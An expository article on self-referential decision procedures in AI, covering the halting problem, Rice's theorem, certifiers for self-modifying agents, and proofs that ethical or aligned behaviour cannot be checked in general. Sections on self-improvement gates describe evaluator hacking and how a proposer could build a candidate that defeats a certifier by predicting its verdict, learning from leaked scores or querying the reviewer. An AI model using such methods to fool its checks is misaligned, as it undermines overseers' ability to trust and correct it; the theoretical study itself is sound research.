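# Self-referential decision procedures in AI systems and the risk of paradoxical self-evaluation

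## What it means for a program to judge its own acts

A self-referential decision procedure judges a set of acts that includes its own operation. Logicians and mathematicians encountered such procedures in the 1930s, when Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and Stephen Kleene worked out what formal systems and machines can establish about themselves. The subject now has practical importance because developers place automated checks between AI agents and the world, and an agent that writes code and calls tools may be able to run the check itself or make its next step depend on the result. Theorists ask when a check can exist that always gives a correct answer. A further question is what an actual program does when no such check can exist.

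*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) illustrates how checking works while an agent runs, using a financial firm's software agent that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. When the agent proposes an action, the system breaks each applicable rule into separate conditions and checks each condition with either a few lines of code or a language model acting as judge. Code can check the disclosure deadline in microseconds by comparing two timestamps, but deciding whether a conflict is material requires judgment, which takes the language model seconds. The choice between code and a language model recurs for every condition of every applicable rule on every action.

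The check is an action too. To carry it out, the agent opens the client's file, perhaps sends it to an outside model, spends money and uses some of the three days. If the firm's rules cover everything the agent does, they cover the check. The Orange Duck's *The Halting Problem and The Moral Arbitrator* (2016), an essay that applies a result about computers to ethics, requires its arbitrator, by definition, to sort acts into moral and immoral without doing anything immoral in the process. If every action needed a prior check, each check would need an earlier one, and the agent could never start. The firm can prevent this regress by approving the checking routine once, in advance. Other difficulties have a different source and remain even with this approval, and explaining them requires some terminology.

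### Verdicts and standards

A decider is a procedure that takes the description of an act or program and returns a verdict, which here means approval or refusal. An act is admissible when it satisfies the standard that the decider exists to apply, whether that standard is ethical, legal or technical. Verdict and standard are separate things. A decider can refuse an admissible act, and the act stays admissible. (A firm could define "admissible" as "whatever the check approves", and its check would then never be wrong, but only because the firm had given up having a standard.)

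A decider is total if it returns a verdict on every description after finitely many steps. It is sound if it never approves an inadmissible act, complete if it approves every admissible one, and correct if it is both sound and complete. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) point out that soundness and completeness are each trivial alone, since a gate can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. Their gates decide whether an AI system may replace itself with a modified version, so soundness means no false approvals and completeness means not blocking genuine progress.

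A decider can be correct without being total. Suppose the standard is "this program eventually prints 1". A decider can run the program and approve it as soon as a 1 appears. This decider is correct because it approves every program that qualifies and no others, but if a program runs forever and prints nothing, it never answers. Stanford University's lecture slides *Turing Machines Part Three* reserve the word "decider" for machines that cannot loop in this way. In the broader sense used here, a decider may fail to be total, and the impossibility results concern deciders that are both total and correct.

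These results also assume a definite standard, which the firm's rules do not always supply. Rhodes calls a condition "decidable" when a fixed procedure can settle it without interpretation. Rhodes's example is a rule that the firm keep its logs for twenty-four months, in contrast to a condition such as "the disclosure is adequate". Rhodes adds that the word is an analogy, since the trouble with "adequate" is that nobody has fully specified it. Undecidability in the mathematical sense is a different problem, which can arise even when a standard is perfectly precise.

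### Three ways for a decider to meet itself

An agent can use its decider to check whether it is permitted to do something in the future, such as send a particular disclosure on Friday. As long as the description of the act is complete before the check begins, the decider handles it the same way it would handle anyone else's act.

It is odder for a program to judge its own act of judging, where it receives a description of its own decision routine and must determine whether running that routine is admissible. The answer is often straightforward. If the rule forbids sending client data outside the firm, someone can read the routine's code to check for such a step, and so can the routine. But the method matters. A routine that tried to judge itself by first simulating its own complete run would never finish, because each simulated run would begin with another simulation.

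The remaining case is an act whose admissibility depends on the verdict. Suppose the firm requires every message to its regulator to be true, and the agent drafts the message "The compliance check approved this message." If the check approves the message, the message is true and therefore admissible. If the check refuses it, the message is false and therefore inadmissible. Either verdict is right once the check has given it, which is odd but harmless. If the message said "refused" instead of "approved", neither verdict would be right, because approval would make the message false and refusal would make it true. That message would be a contrary act, one that makes the verdict on itself false.

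Only some self-reference causes trouble, and this is also true of ordinary sentences. *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", with "This sentence is true", which leads to no contradiction, and "This sentence contains four words", which is false. The wording alone doesn't always show whether a sentence is paradoxical. In an example the entry takes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, Nixon says that everything Jones says about Watergate is true, while Jones says that most of what Nixon says about Watergate is false. Normally both claims have ordinary truth values. They produce a paradox only if Jones's other statements are all true and exactly half of Nixon's others are false. Two agents that audit each other's reports could get into the same position, depending on what else the reports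 contained.

Two papers address what makes self-reference harmful. Prokopenko, Harré and colleagues (2017), in *Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics*, compare formal systems, computer programs and cellular automata (grids of cells that update by fixed rules) and name three factors behind undecidability: programs can serve as data, the system has potentially infinite room to compute in, and it can implement negation. In the regulator example, negation turns "approved" into "refused". Sifnaios (2026), in *The gate of self-address*, a preprint by an independent researcher that relies on classical proof techniques, puts the boundary at a single feature of the language in which acts are written, a construct that lets an item query the verdict on itself. Some languages are simple enough that a total and correct decider exists for everything expressible in them, but adding this construct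 makes such a decider impossible. The proof also requires that the item can turn the answer into behaviour, so an act that could only read its verdict would be harmless.

### How a program gets hold of its own text

An act can query the verdict on itself only if it can pass its own description to the decider. This is possible because a program is a file, and a file is a string of symbols that another program can take as input. Interpreters and virtual machines take a program as data and carry out its instructions. In 1936 Turing described the general version, a universal machine that takes the encoding of any machine together with an input and does whatever that machine would do on that input. Moser and colleagues treat AI agents the same way. A model checkpoint plus the code that runs it is a finite binary string, which can be read as a natural number. "Agent 5,812" then refers to a specific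 piece of software, and a decider is a function on numbers.

A program can take any program as input, including itself. Less obviously, a program can be written to use its own text without being given that text as input. This follows from Kleene's recursion theorem. Let f be any computable rule that turns every program text into some program text. Then there is a program e that gives the same result as f(e) on every input, though their texts may differ.

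For example, let f be the rule that takes a text e and returns the program "read an input; accept it if it equals e, otherwise reject it". Applying f only requires pasting e into a template. The theorem guarantees that some e behaves like f(e), so this e is a program that accepts exactly one input, its own source code. The Stanford University slides give the same example as a short program that calls a method named mySource().

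A natural objection is that a program containing a complete copy of itself would need a copy inside the copy, without end. The University of Delaware's *Machine Self-Reference*, a page by the computer scientist John Case, answers with a robot that has a transparent front and stands before a mirror. It sees its whole mechanism reflected and copies it onto a board. The copy sits on the board, outside the robot, so the robot has a full description of itself and no regress begins. Software without a mirror can use a trick that Case likens to the way single cells reproduce, and it fits into two lines of the programming language Python:

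```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template. The second prints the template with a copy of itself inserted into the gap, so the output is exactly these two lines. The program uses the stored text both as the pattern for its output and as the text inserted into that pattern. If a programmer replaces the print step with another operation, the program can measure its own text, encrypt it, or pass it to a decider.

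Two theorems limit what such a decider can do. Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell correctly, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. Rice's theorem is that, for any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, no program that always halts can correctly tell which programs have it.

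Both results rule out a single procedure that works for all programs, but they allow a check that is correct for a particular program or for a large and useful class of programs. Rice's theorem also applies only to what a program computes. Inspecting a program's text can show whether it has more than a thousand lines or contains a command to delete files, but it cannot, in general, show whether the program would ever reach that command.

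### A paradox and an impossibility proof

Arguments for such theorems resemble the liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "This sentence is not true." If the sentence is true, then it is not true, because that is what it states. If it is not true, then what it states is correct, so it is true. Both assumptions lead to a contradiction, even though the sentence is made of ordinary words. Philosophers have responded by revising the concept of truth, restricting which sentences a truth predicate may apply to, and in some cases accepting that a sentence can be both true and false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no commonly agreed solution.

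A running program does something definite at each step, and it either eventually stops with a definite output or runs forever. It cannot do both. So if assuming that a decider with certain properties exists implies that some program both stops and does not stop, then no such decider can exist.

The Stanford University slides illustrate the point with arithmetic. If there were a greatest integer g, then g + 1 would be greater than the greatest integer. The contradiction comes from assuming that g exists, not from the addition. The slides also describe a town whose only gardener, a resident, mows the lawns of exactly those residents who do not mow their own. No gardener can satisfy this rule, because it requires the gardener to mow their own lawn if and only if they do not mow it. A real gardener given this rule would still either mow their own lawn or not, and would break the rule either way.

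That town has both a contradictory specification and something real that breaches it, two things that discussions of "paradoxical" AI systems often confuse. A firm can write "total and correct for all programs" into its requirements and buy a product advertised as meeting them. The product will run, and the contradiction won't make it crash or freeze. The Orange Duck presents this as a bug report in which a programmer publishes a function that supposedly decides halting, and a user complains that it keeps returning the wrong answer for one package.

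When a real decider cannot reach a correct verdict, it can do one of three things, one of which is to give a wrong answer. A decider that wrongly approves an act is unsound, and one that wrongly refuses an act is incomplete. In a log, such an error looks the same as ordinary unreliability, such as a language model misreading a client's file and calling a material conflict immaterial. A better model or a second reading may fix the misreading, but an error forced by self-reference will persist as long as the decider always returns a verdict and its range of acts is unrestricted.

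The decider can also abstain by stopping and reporting that it has reached no verdict, and it may pass the case to a person. This openly gives up totality, since some cases get no verdict. In a system that blocks every act it hasn't approved, abstaining has the same effect as refusing. It lets no inadmissible acts through, but it also blocks some admissible ones. A system that acts only on a proof of safety abstains in this way whenever it stops searching without finding a proof. Löb's theorem limits what such a system can prove about its own reliability.

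Sifnaios's impossibility theorem has three cases for a program that checks its own acts: it returns a wrong yes, returns a wrong no, or never finishes. The last is the most awkward for whoever is waiting, because no general method can distinguish a check that will never finish from one that needs another minute. Engineers therefore set a time limit after which the program abstains, but this also cuts off some checks that were about to return the right answer.

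## Why no program can correctly judge every act that depends on its verdict

The moral arbitrator in The Orange Duck's essay is a person who reads a description of the world from one note and a description of an act from another. He applies a "very clever test", then presses a green button if nothing immoral would come of doing that act in that world, and a red button otherwise. The construction follows the halting problem, with acts in place of programs, worlds in place of inputs, and doing something immoral in place of running forever.

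The essay's other character, the contrarian, can perform only one act. He writes a description on both notes, hands them to the arbitrator and watches which button the arbitrator presses. If it is green, the contrarian does something immoral, and if it is red, he does nothing. By convention, a description of a world lists the acts that would bring it about, so the text of an act can also describe a world. Both notes can therefore contain the text of the contrarian's own act, and the arbitrator then has to judge the act the contrarian is performing.

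| Arbitrator's button | What the contrarian then does | Was the act moral? | The verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green ("moral") | Something immoral | No | Wrong |
| Red ("immoral") | Nothing | Yes | Wrong |

A cleverer test would not help, because the contrarian acts only on the verdict, however the arbitrator reached it. The Orange Duck notes that the same problem arises outside morality, with questions such as whether a door will open or whether Bob will go to the shops, provided that someone can ask for the forecast and then make it false.

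The argument works only if the contrarian can commit some immoral act and doing nothing is never immoral. The Orange Duck concedes that the second condition is arguable. A lifeguard who does nothing while a swimmer drowns may well be acting immorally, so if the contrarian were that lifeguard, red would be the right verdict.

### The same argument for software updates

Moser and colleagues replace "moral" with "better than the present agent". Their decider, which they call a certifier, is a function V(p,q), where p is the number of the present agent and q is the number of a proposed replacement. It always returns 1 for approval or 0 for refusal. They measure quality with a deliberately crude score J. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when run on the input 0, and 0 otherwise. The replacement q is an improvement exactly when J(q) > J(p).

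Suppose that V is correct for all pairs. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0 and anything that outputs 1 is an improvement on it. Now take the following candidate q:

```
on input 0:
    if V(p, q) = 1, output 0
    if V(p, q) = 0, output 1
```

The program q passes its own number to V and reverses the answer. Kleene's recursion theorem allows this self-reference because filling a program's number into the template is computable.

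If V approves q, then q outputs 0 and scores 0, so V is unsound because it has approved something that is no improvement. If V refuses q, then q outputs 1 and scores 1, so V is incomplete because it has refused a real improvement. Therefore, no certifier that always answers is both sound and complete for every pair of programs (Theorem 1).

For each V, the proof supplies a contrary candidate, but no single candidate defeats every V. For example, the contrary candidate for a certifier that refuses everything outputs 1, and a certifier that approves everything would have judged that candidate correctly. Every contrary candidate has a definite score, and somebody else can know it.

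Moser and colleagues regard a candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted as the formal counterpart of evaluator hacking, in which a system that proposes changes learns to satisfy the check instead of improving. The analogy is only partial, because the proof also requires the candidate to be good if rejected, and a system trained to win approval gains nothing from that property. The theorem shows that a perfect certifier cannot exist, but it does not establish how often a real proposer will fool an imperfect one.

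The proof uses a crude score for convenience, but it works for any score that depends only on what a program computes and takes at least two values, one better than the other. Expected reward in a simulated environment or the success rate on a benchmark would qualify.

The argument resembles the usual proof that the halting problem is undecidable. In that proof, a program takes another program p as input, uses a supposed halting test to check whether p would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Running this program on its own text produces the contradiction. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) trace the proof's history in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*. Neither the proof nor the word "halt" appears in Turing's 1936 paper, although many books credit the proof to it. Turing designed his machines to run forever. He proved, among other things, that no procedure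 can determine whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, a problem that is easy to translate into the halting problem and back. The familiar proof appears in Kleene's 1952 textbook, and Martin Davis introduced the phrase "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, since he supplied nearly everything the proof needs.

Moser and colleagues claim no new technique, and they describe Theorem 1, with p held fixed, as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. The contributions they claim are a model of an update loop with exactly stated guarantees, an extension to searching, and a positive result for time-limited checks. They also claim to give an explicit candidate, whereas Rice's theorem shows only that no decider exists. The paper comes with a version of the main theorems in Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can verify.

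### Looking for one good candidate

A developer might not need a verdict on every patch a model proposes, since finding one that helps, even among a thousand, would be enough. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a searcher, a program that receives the current agent p and the code of whatever generates the proposals. The searcher must always stop and return either one of the proposals or the report "none found". Soundness now means any proposal it returns is an improvement. Their weakened form of completeness means it never reports "none found" when the proposals include an improvement.

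Theorem 2 shows that this is still impossible if the searcher must handle every generator, even though being able to skip confusing proposals and read the generator's code seems to make the task much easier. The proof uses a generator whose first proposal is a contrary program q and whose other proposals are all copies of p. On input 0, q runs the searcher on this same generator, outputs 0 if the searcher picked q, and outputs 1 if the searcher did anything else. The recursion theorem again makes the self-reference possible, this time by giving the generator access to its own code.

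The searcher has three options, and each gives a wrong answer. If it returns q, then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If it returns p, that is the current agent, which is not an improvement on itself. If it reports "none found", then q outputs 1 and is an improvement that the searcher missed. Skipping q doesn't help, because the list contains no other improvement. If the generator also offered one plainly good patch, the searcher could return that instead, so Theorem 2 applies to worst-case generators and doesn't show that search fails with typical ones.

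### Random, hidden and stateful deciders

Contrary acts rely on predicting the verdict, but a certifier cannot escape them by making its verdict random. Proposition 1 of Moser and colleagues rules out any certifier that tosses coins, finishes whatever the coins show, and gives the wrong answer with probability at most 1/3 on every pair of programs. The proof turns such a certifier into an ordinary one, which is already known to be impossible.

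A certifier that tosses two coins has four possible runs, and a program without coins can simulate all four and count the approvals. In general, the tosses form a tree that splits in two at each toss. Every path through the tree ends, so the whole tree is finite by König's lemma. The simulating program can therefore compute the exact probability of approval. It approves if that probability is at least 1/2 and refuses otherwise. The original certifier approves real improvements with probability at least 2/3 and everything else with probability at most 1/3, so the simulating program would never be wrong, which Theorem 1 has shown to be impossible.

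Twenty coin tosses give about a million possible runs, so simulating them all soon becomes impractical as the number of tosses grows, but the theorem sets no limit on time. Against a certifier that uses random tosses, the contrary candidate counts the verdicts across all the runs and acts against the majority. The certifier could still approve that candidate about half the time, but this would break the error bound. Reflective oracles use this freedom to randomize.

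Secrecy protects a certifier differently. The proof builds the contrary candidate from the certifier's code, so a proposer without the code cannot follow the same steps. The candidate still exists, so the certifier still cannot be correct on all inputs. Moser and colleagues add that secrecy becomes less effective over time, because a proposer that sees enough approvals and refusals, or reads the reviewer's comments, can learn to predict the certifier. If its predictions are right nine times in ten, it can build a candidate that reverses the verdict nine times in ten, which may be enough to cause problems.

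A certifier with memory may give the same candidate different verdicts at different times. With its memory fixed at any reachable state s, however, it is an ordinary certifier V_s(p,q), so by Theorem 1 it has a contrary candidate. The certifier may judge that candidate correctly after its memory changes, but it will then fail to judge some other candidate correctly.

A human reviewer can also be defeated unless the act is settled before the verdict comes out. Moser and colleagues observe that their theorems do not constrain a gate that consults a human, because such a gate is not a computable procedure. Their proof does not apply because no program can contain a copy of the human reviewer. But the arbitrator with his two buttons is also human, and the contrarian defeats him without a copy, by asking for his verdict. A reviewer is in the same position whenever an agent learns the decision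 before it acts and can still change what it does.

### What the proof needs

All these arguments rest on four premises: the decider always returns a verdict, and the verdict is always right; the act can obtain the verdict; its behaviour can depend on the verdict; and that behaviour can be either admissible or inadmissible.

A program that does the opposite of its verdict cannot act until it has the verdict. In *The Halting Paradox*, Stoddart (2019) considers a program S that loops forever if a halting test H reports that S stops, and stops otherwise. If H works by analysing S, it reaches the call to H(S), which is the question it started with, with no new information. H therefore never returns, and S never stops because it is stuck waiting for H at its first step, before its loop.

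Stoddart then writes an amended test for only three programs: one that does nothing, one that loops, and S. When something other than S calls the test on S, it returns "does not halt", which is correct. When S itself makes the call, the test prints an error message instead of a verdict. The test distinguishes the two cases by checking the return address, the place in memory where the computer will resume after the call. The amended test never returns a wrong verdict, but it sometimes returns no verdict at all.

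The correctness of the verdict supplies the contradiction, since a fallible decider can simply get the contrary act wrong.

Computability matters because it lets the act obtain the verdict, as the argument assumes. If the decider is a program, any other program can contain a copy of it. The contrarian doesn't need a copy because he can ask the arbitrator directly. Moser and colleagues list three ways an agent proposing an action in a multi-agent system can get this information: it can query the reviewer, learn from the outcomes of earlier rounds, or read leaked scores and comments. Closing all three channels prevents the construction in practice, because a proposer that knows nothing about the reviewer can't design a proposal to contradict its verdict. They regard this as a strong restriction, typical of very conservative pipelines.

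A program needs few language features to respond to a verdict about itself. Huizing, Kuiper and Verhoeff, in *Generalizations of Rice's Theorem, Applicable to Executable and Non-Executable Formalisms*, identified what a language must provide for the argument to work. It must be able to express constant answers and if-else, apply one named function inside another, and let a function refer to its own name. (If the property concerns a function's value at a particular input, a way to pack two texts into one can replace the self-reference.) The argument doesn't require halting, and the language need not even be one that a computer can run.

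They also show what happens when only one kind of behaviour is possible. Their simplest language has variables, assignments and if-else but no loops, so every program in it stops. A one-line program that always outputs "YES" correctly decides halting for the whole language, and no contrary program can make its answer wrong, because none can loop. For software updates, if every agent had the same score, a certifier that refused everything would be correct.

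### Self-judgment without a reversal

A decider can correctly judge many of its own acts if giving an answer doesn't make that answer wrong. For example, a total decider finishes on every input by assumption, so when it is asked whether its own run on a certain input will finish, it only has to recognise its own text to correctly answer "yes".

In *Epimenides, Gödel, Turing* (2020), the computer scientist Eric Hehner gives an example of an act that depends on its own verdict without causing a contradiction. A program named "straight" runs a halting test on itself, then stops if the verdict is that it stops and loops if the verdict is that it loops. Either verdict is correct, as with the message to the regulator that reports its own approval. The problem, if there is one, is that the definition of halting doesn't settle which verdict the test should give, because the program's behavior depends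 on that verdict.

### Does the question depend on who answers it?

Hehner uses such examples to support a larger claim. According to *History of my Problems with the Halting Problem* (2013), he has maintained since 1986 that the proofs about halting contain a serious flaw. He accepts there that self-reference is not inherently inconsistent. His objection concerns the program he calls "twist", which loops if a test named "halts" reports that "twist" stops, and stops otherwise. Both possible reports are therefore wrong. In Hehner's view, calling halting incomputable suggests that one of the reports is right but cannot be computed. He concludes that the specification of "halts" is inconsistent, as the liar sentence is.

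Stoddart supports him with the set of three programs. A table of correct answers would have "true" for the program that does nothing and "false" for the one that loops, but there is no correct entry for S. The reasoning that supposedly shows the limits of computation applies even to these three tiny programs, so Stoddart doubts that the result has anything to do with computing power.

Hehner later narrowed the claim. On his web page *the Halting Problem*, he now holds that the inconsistency arises only when the testing program must be written in the same language as the programs it tests. His argument relies on what he calls subjective specifications, where the required behaviour depends on who carries it out. His example is the question "Can Carol correctly answer 'no' to this question?" If Carol answers "no", she denies that her own answer can be correct. If she answers "yes", she says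 that "no" would have been correct. Carol therefore cannot answer correctly, but Dave can correctly answer "no".

Hehner suspects that halting is a question of this kind. No Pascal program can decide halting for all Pascal programs, because "twist" can call it. But Pascal programs cannot call Python programs, so perhaps a Python program could do it. He suggests the same for two identical, unconnected computers, one running the test and the other holding the programs being tested. In *Diagonalize Then Reduce* (2016), he grants that nobody can write a program in a language L that computes halting for all programs in L, but denies that this makes halting incomputable. He prefers this view because he sees no inconsistency in asking for the Python program, a reason he himself describes as weak.

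The standard reply is that "twist" becomes a complete program only when somebody supplies actual code for "halts", and its behaviour is then definite. If that code reports "stops", "twist" loops, and any other program that reports "loops" is correct. Stoddart's table has a gap because H there stands for whatever the right answer is. If real code replaces H, the gap is filled by a single right answer, which differs from the one the code gives. Stoddart's amended test is a small demonstration of this, since it answers correctly when called from outside S.

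Huizing, Kuiper and Verhoeff (2010) made this point more technically in *Halting Still Standing*. Hehner had argued that a halting function for specifications leads to the same contradiction as one for programs, even though nobody assumes that specifications are computable. The three found he had tacitly assumed that the equation defining the contrary specification has a solution. Programs require no such assumption, since a programmer can write the contrary program down. In their later paper on Rice's theorem, Huizing and colleagues wrote that the halting function is well defined and that the question is whether a given language can express it.

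The dispute remains unresolved. In the blog exchange *Eric Hehner Replies*, Shallit (2013) objected that Hehner never identifies the exact line of the textbook proof he rejects. Hehner replied that his paper does this for more than one line. He also disclosed that he had refereed the 2010 reply by Huizing and colleagues and recommended publication, finding that its points were valid but did not refute his own.

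Writing the testing program in Python does not avoid the problem. Suppose a Python program could take the text of any Pascal program and correctly report whether it stops. A programmer could write a Python interpreter in Pascal and use it to run the testing program, which would give the same answers. Now let "twist" call the interpreter to test its own text, then do the opposite of what the answer predicts. That answer is wrong, and the Python program gives the same wrong answer when run directly, although "twist" never called it. Keeping the two computers disconnected does not help either, because anyone can copy the testing program from one to the other.

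Hehner answers that a translated program may behave differently from the original, and he is right about programs that check which language or machine they run on. But a careful interpreter can report "Python" whenever the program checks, so the answers agree again. The example of Carol and Dave correctly shows that an outsider can be right about any single contrary act where the original decider is wrong. It is misleading about the whole class of such acts, because there is also a contrary question that Dave cannot answer correctly.

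An outside decider can correctly judge every program in a language when those programs are too weak to imitate it. Huizing and colleagues add an instruction that hangs forever to their loop-free language. No program in the extended language can determine which of that language's programs hang. A program in a language with loops can do so easily by replacing every hanging instruction with one that records "NO" and then running the modified program, which always finishes.

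## Proofs that ethical or aligned behaviour cannot be checked in general

Several papers restate these impossibility results for robots and AI models, with "ethical", "legal" or "aligned" as the property to check. In every case the decider checks some other program, so the results are not limits on what a machine can know about itself. In several of the proofs, that program never receives the verdict. Hiding the verdict can therefore block proofs that rely on the program acting contrary to it, but it does not affect the others.

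### A robot that must clear or detain a suspect

The trolley problem is a puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley from one group of people towards another. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) look for a version in which a robot has no excuse for choosing wrongly. In their first three versions, the excuse is that both options are bad, that a suspect may still change her mind, or that the agent doesn't know the switch has rusted and cannot move. The fourth removes all these excuses.

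An engineer with a criminal past has written the software that controls a railway switch. She delivers it in person with its source code, and a robot must decide whether to detain her. The robot should keep her in custody if the software would ever send a trolley onto a track where people are working, and should eventually release her if it never would. The robot has the code, which determines the answer, and has no deadline.

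Englert and colleagues prove that no program can decide this correctly for every piece of software the engineer might deliver. They also let her promise that her software runs in linear time, which means that on an input of n bits it stops within c·n + c steps, for some constant c that she discloses. Software like this can't loop forever, so the halting problem seems to drop out. Their Proposition 10 shows that the decision is still impossible in general. Take any program B and any input y for it, and suppose the engineer delivers this:

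```
on input z:
    let n be the length of z
    run B on y for n steps
    if B has stopped, send the trolley towards the workers
    otherwise, keep it on the safe track
```

Each run is short because the number of steps grows only in proportion to the length of the input. If B stops on y after a million steps, every input of at least a million bits causes an accident and every shorter one is harmless. If B never stops, the software is safe on all inputs. A robot that could always tell safe software from malicious software could therefore solve the halting problem.

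The engineer's software is hard to judge because it accepts infinitely many inputs. If the switch accepted at most 1,000 bits, the robot could in principle test every input, and for the program above, one input of each length would be enough. Self-reference comes in only through the standard proof that the halting problem is undecidable. The robot isn't judging itself, and its verdict is never used by the software, so the software would be just as hard to judge if the robot kept the verdict secret.

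The robot will eventually expose any malicious program by trying longer and longer inputs, but it can never finish clearing a good one this way. If it held each engineer until it had an answer, it would therefore detain some innocent engineers forever. Englert and colleagues recommend that producers of intelligent machines supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. The engineer would then have to produce the proof, but she could write her program with it in mind. Checking a finished proof is routine, although the robot would still detain an engineer who had safe software but no proof.

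Englert and colleagues add that somebody could apply Proposition 10 to the robot's software instead of the engineer's. Someone other than the robot would then be examining that software.

### Robots that can consult their observer

The result in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* does involve a contrary act. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) consider an observer who reads a robot's program, watches the robot at work, and must determine whether it will always obey certain rules. Their robots repeat a cycle of sensing, planning and acting. Every cycle ends in finite time, so theorems about programs that compute one answer and may never stop don't apply directly.

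Their first theorem takes a robot that always obeys the rules and has it also run another 100 steps of some chosen computation in each cycle. If that computation ever stops, the robot switches to a program that sometimes breaks the rules. An algorithm that could always determine whether a robot will stay obedient would therefore solve the halting problem. The robot's behaviour does not depend on the observer, just as the engineer's software does not depend on the robot that judges it. The proof needs a robot with unlimited memory, because an unfinished computation may require more and more storage.

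Real robots have limited memory, so van Leeuwen and Wiedermann prove a second theorem, which asks the observer to judge only a single message. One robot is about to send an instruction to another. The observer has a module that receives both robots' programs, the recipient's internal state and the situation the recipient faces, and it must report whether the instruction will be ethical. Suppose the recipient faces a dilemma in which the observer considers "go left" ethical advice and "go right" unethical advice. A programmer can then build a robot A that works as follows:

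```
when about to instruct robot B in this dilemma:
    ask the module whether a robot with B's program,
        instructing B here, would send an ethical message
    if the module answers yes, send "go right"
    if the module answers no, send "go left"
```

A asks about B's program, but B may be a copy of A, running the same program. A is then asking what a robot with its own program would send in this dilemma. That is the message A is about to send, so A's instruction is a contrary act and either answer is wrong. The copy gives A access to a description of itself. Moser and colleagues used Kleene's recursion theorem to obtain such a description for their contrary candidate.

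Unusually for a theorem of this kind, Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's result covers modules that are "algorithmic or otherwise", because the proof does not depend on how the module works. It requires the module to give a definite answer, to always give the same answer to the same question, and to be available to A. A physical device that no program could imitate would also fail if the robots could query it. The model also lists exceptional situations, including the dilemma, in which a robot's instruction may depend only on the recipient's program, state and situation. Because the sender's own state is excluded, A's question and the observer's question must have the same answer.

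The proof depends mostly on the assumption that robots can query the module. Planning always ends in this model, and in the exceptional situations the module receives everything that the message depends on. An observer could therefore run the sender's planning step on a separate computer, read the message and judge it before the robot sends it. This works for every robot that cannot query the observer's simulation. The simulation would never finish for A, because simulating A would mean simulating the module that is simulating A. Stoddart's halting test has the same circularity.

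Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann exclude this solution by requiring the module to be efficient enough for the robots to run it themselves. They also prove a version without memory limits, but the robots can query the module in that version too. Neither version covers a verifier on a larger computer that the robots cannot reach or imitate. For practical verification, they suggest either limiting which programs the robots may run or avoiding the need to check such properties.

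### Alignment and machines that always stop

An AI system is aligned if it does what its designers intend. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues ask whether a verifier could read the code of any AI model and decide whether the model is aligned. They build on *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), in which Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used the halting problem to argue that no program can decide, for every AI system, whether it would harm humans.

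Melo and colleagues assume a computable judge J(i,o), itself very hard to build, that determines whether output o is acceptable for input i. They argue that even with J, no verifier can decide in general whether every output a model would ever give is acceptable. In their informal proof, an adversarial model runs the verifier on its own code and then acts contrary to the verdict. Their formal proof, which they acknowledge is essentially Rice's theorem, uses the halting problem and needs no such adversary, so the impossibility remains even if no model can ever see the verdict on itself.

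Judging one output is much easier than judging all of a model's possible outputs, so Melo and colleagues propose a filter. The system runs the model and passes its output to J. If J rejects the output, the system returns a stock answer that J is certain to accept. Provided the model always stops, the combined system's output always passes J, however bad the model is. They acknowledge that the stock answers may make the system less accurate and that defining J remains the main difficulty.

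A neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers always stops. A language model runs such a network repeatedly to produce text one piece at a time, and it may never produce the marker that ends its answer, so developers cap the number of steps. An agent runs the language model inside another loop, which may also run forever and leave J with no final output to judge. In their earlier preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo and colleagues propose a counter, or a parameter inside the model, that forces the whole agent into a final state after a limited number of steps, and no input could move it out of that state. They suggest allowing about 32 (2⁵) final states so that human specialists could examine each one.

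Melo and colleagues also claim in the preprint that an autonomous system's alignment and other properties become decidable once the system is certain to halt. The railway software shows that halting alone is not enough. It stops on every input within a predictable number of steps, yet no program can decide for all software of this kind whether it is safe. Halting is enough if inputs also have a maximum length, as in Melo and colleagues' example, where the network receives L bits and a verifier can try all 2^L inputs. Melo and colleagues also stress that making alignment decidable doesn't make a system aligned, because the check may find that it is not.

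### Who verifies the verifier?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a June 2026 preprint by Gumbau Mezquita, rejects the proposal to rely on machines that halt. Gumbau Mezquita grants that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but objects that a system able to rewrite itself might become any of an unlimited number of finite systems. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can determine, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it holds in all finite structures.

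But a program that rewrites itself on a computer with fixed memory is still part of one finite system, so the exhaustive search would cover all its later versions. Gumbau Mezquita's objection applies when the system can keep acquiring hardware, because its possible states then have no fixed limit.

He also proves a theorem about the updates, in which a fixed rule turns each program into its successor. For suitable rules, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the update preserves its safety status, meaning that both versions are safe or both are unsafe. He concludes that even if people know the current version is safe, no algorithm can predict whether the next one will be.

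This conclusion is too strong. In Gumbau Mezquita's own example, a program counts as "safe" if it gives an answer on every input, and the update removes every answer except the one for input 0. The updated program is therefore never safe, and anyone who knows that the current program is safe can predict that the update will make it unsafe. The theorem still holds here, but only because no algorithm can always tell whether the current program is safe.

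For other update rules, the conclusion is correct. Suppose a program is safe if it answers 0 on input 0, and each update replaces its answer on every input with its old answer on the next input. Predicting whether a safe program stays safe after one update then requires determining whether it answers 0 on input 1, which no algorithm can do for all programs. How predictable an update is therefore depends on its rule, which developers partly control.

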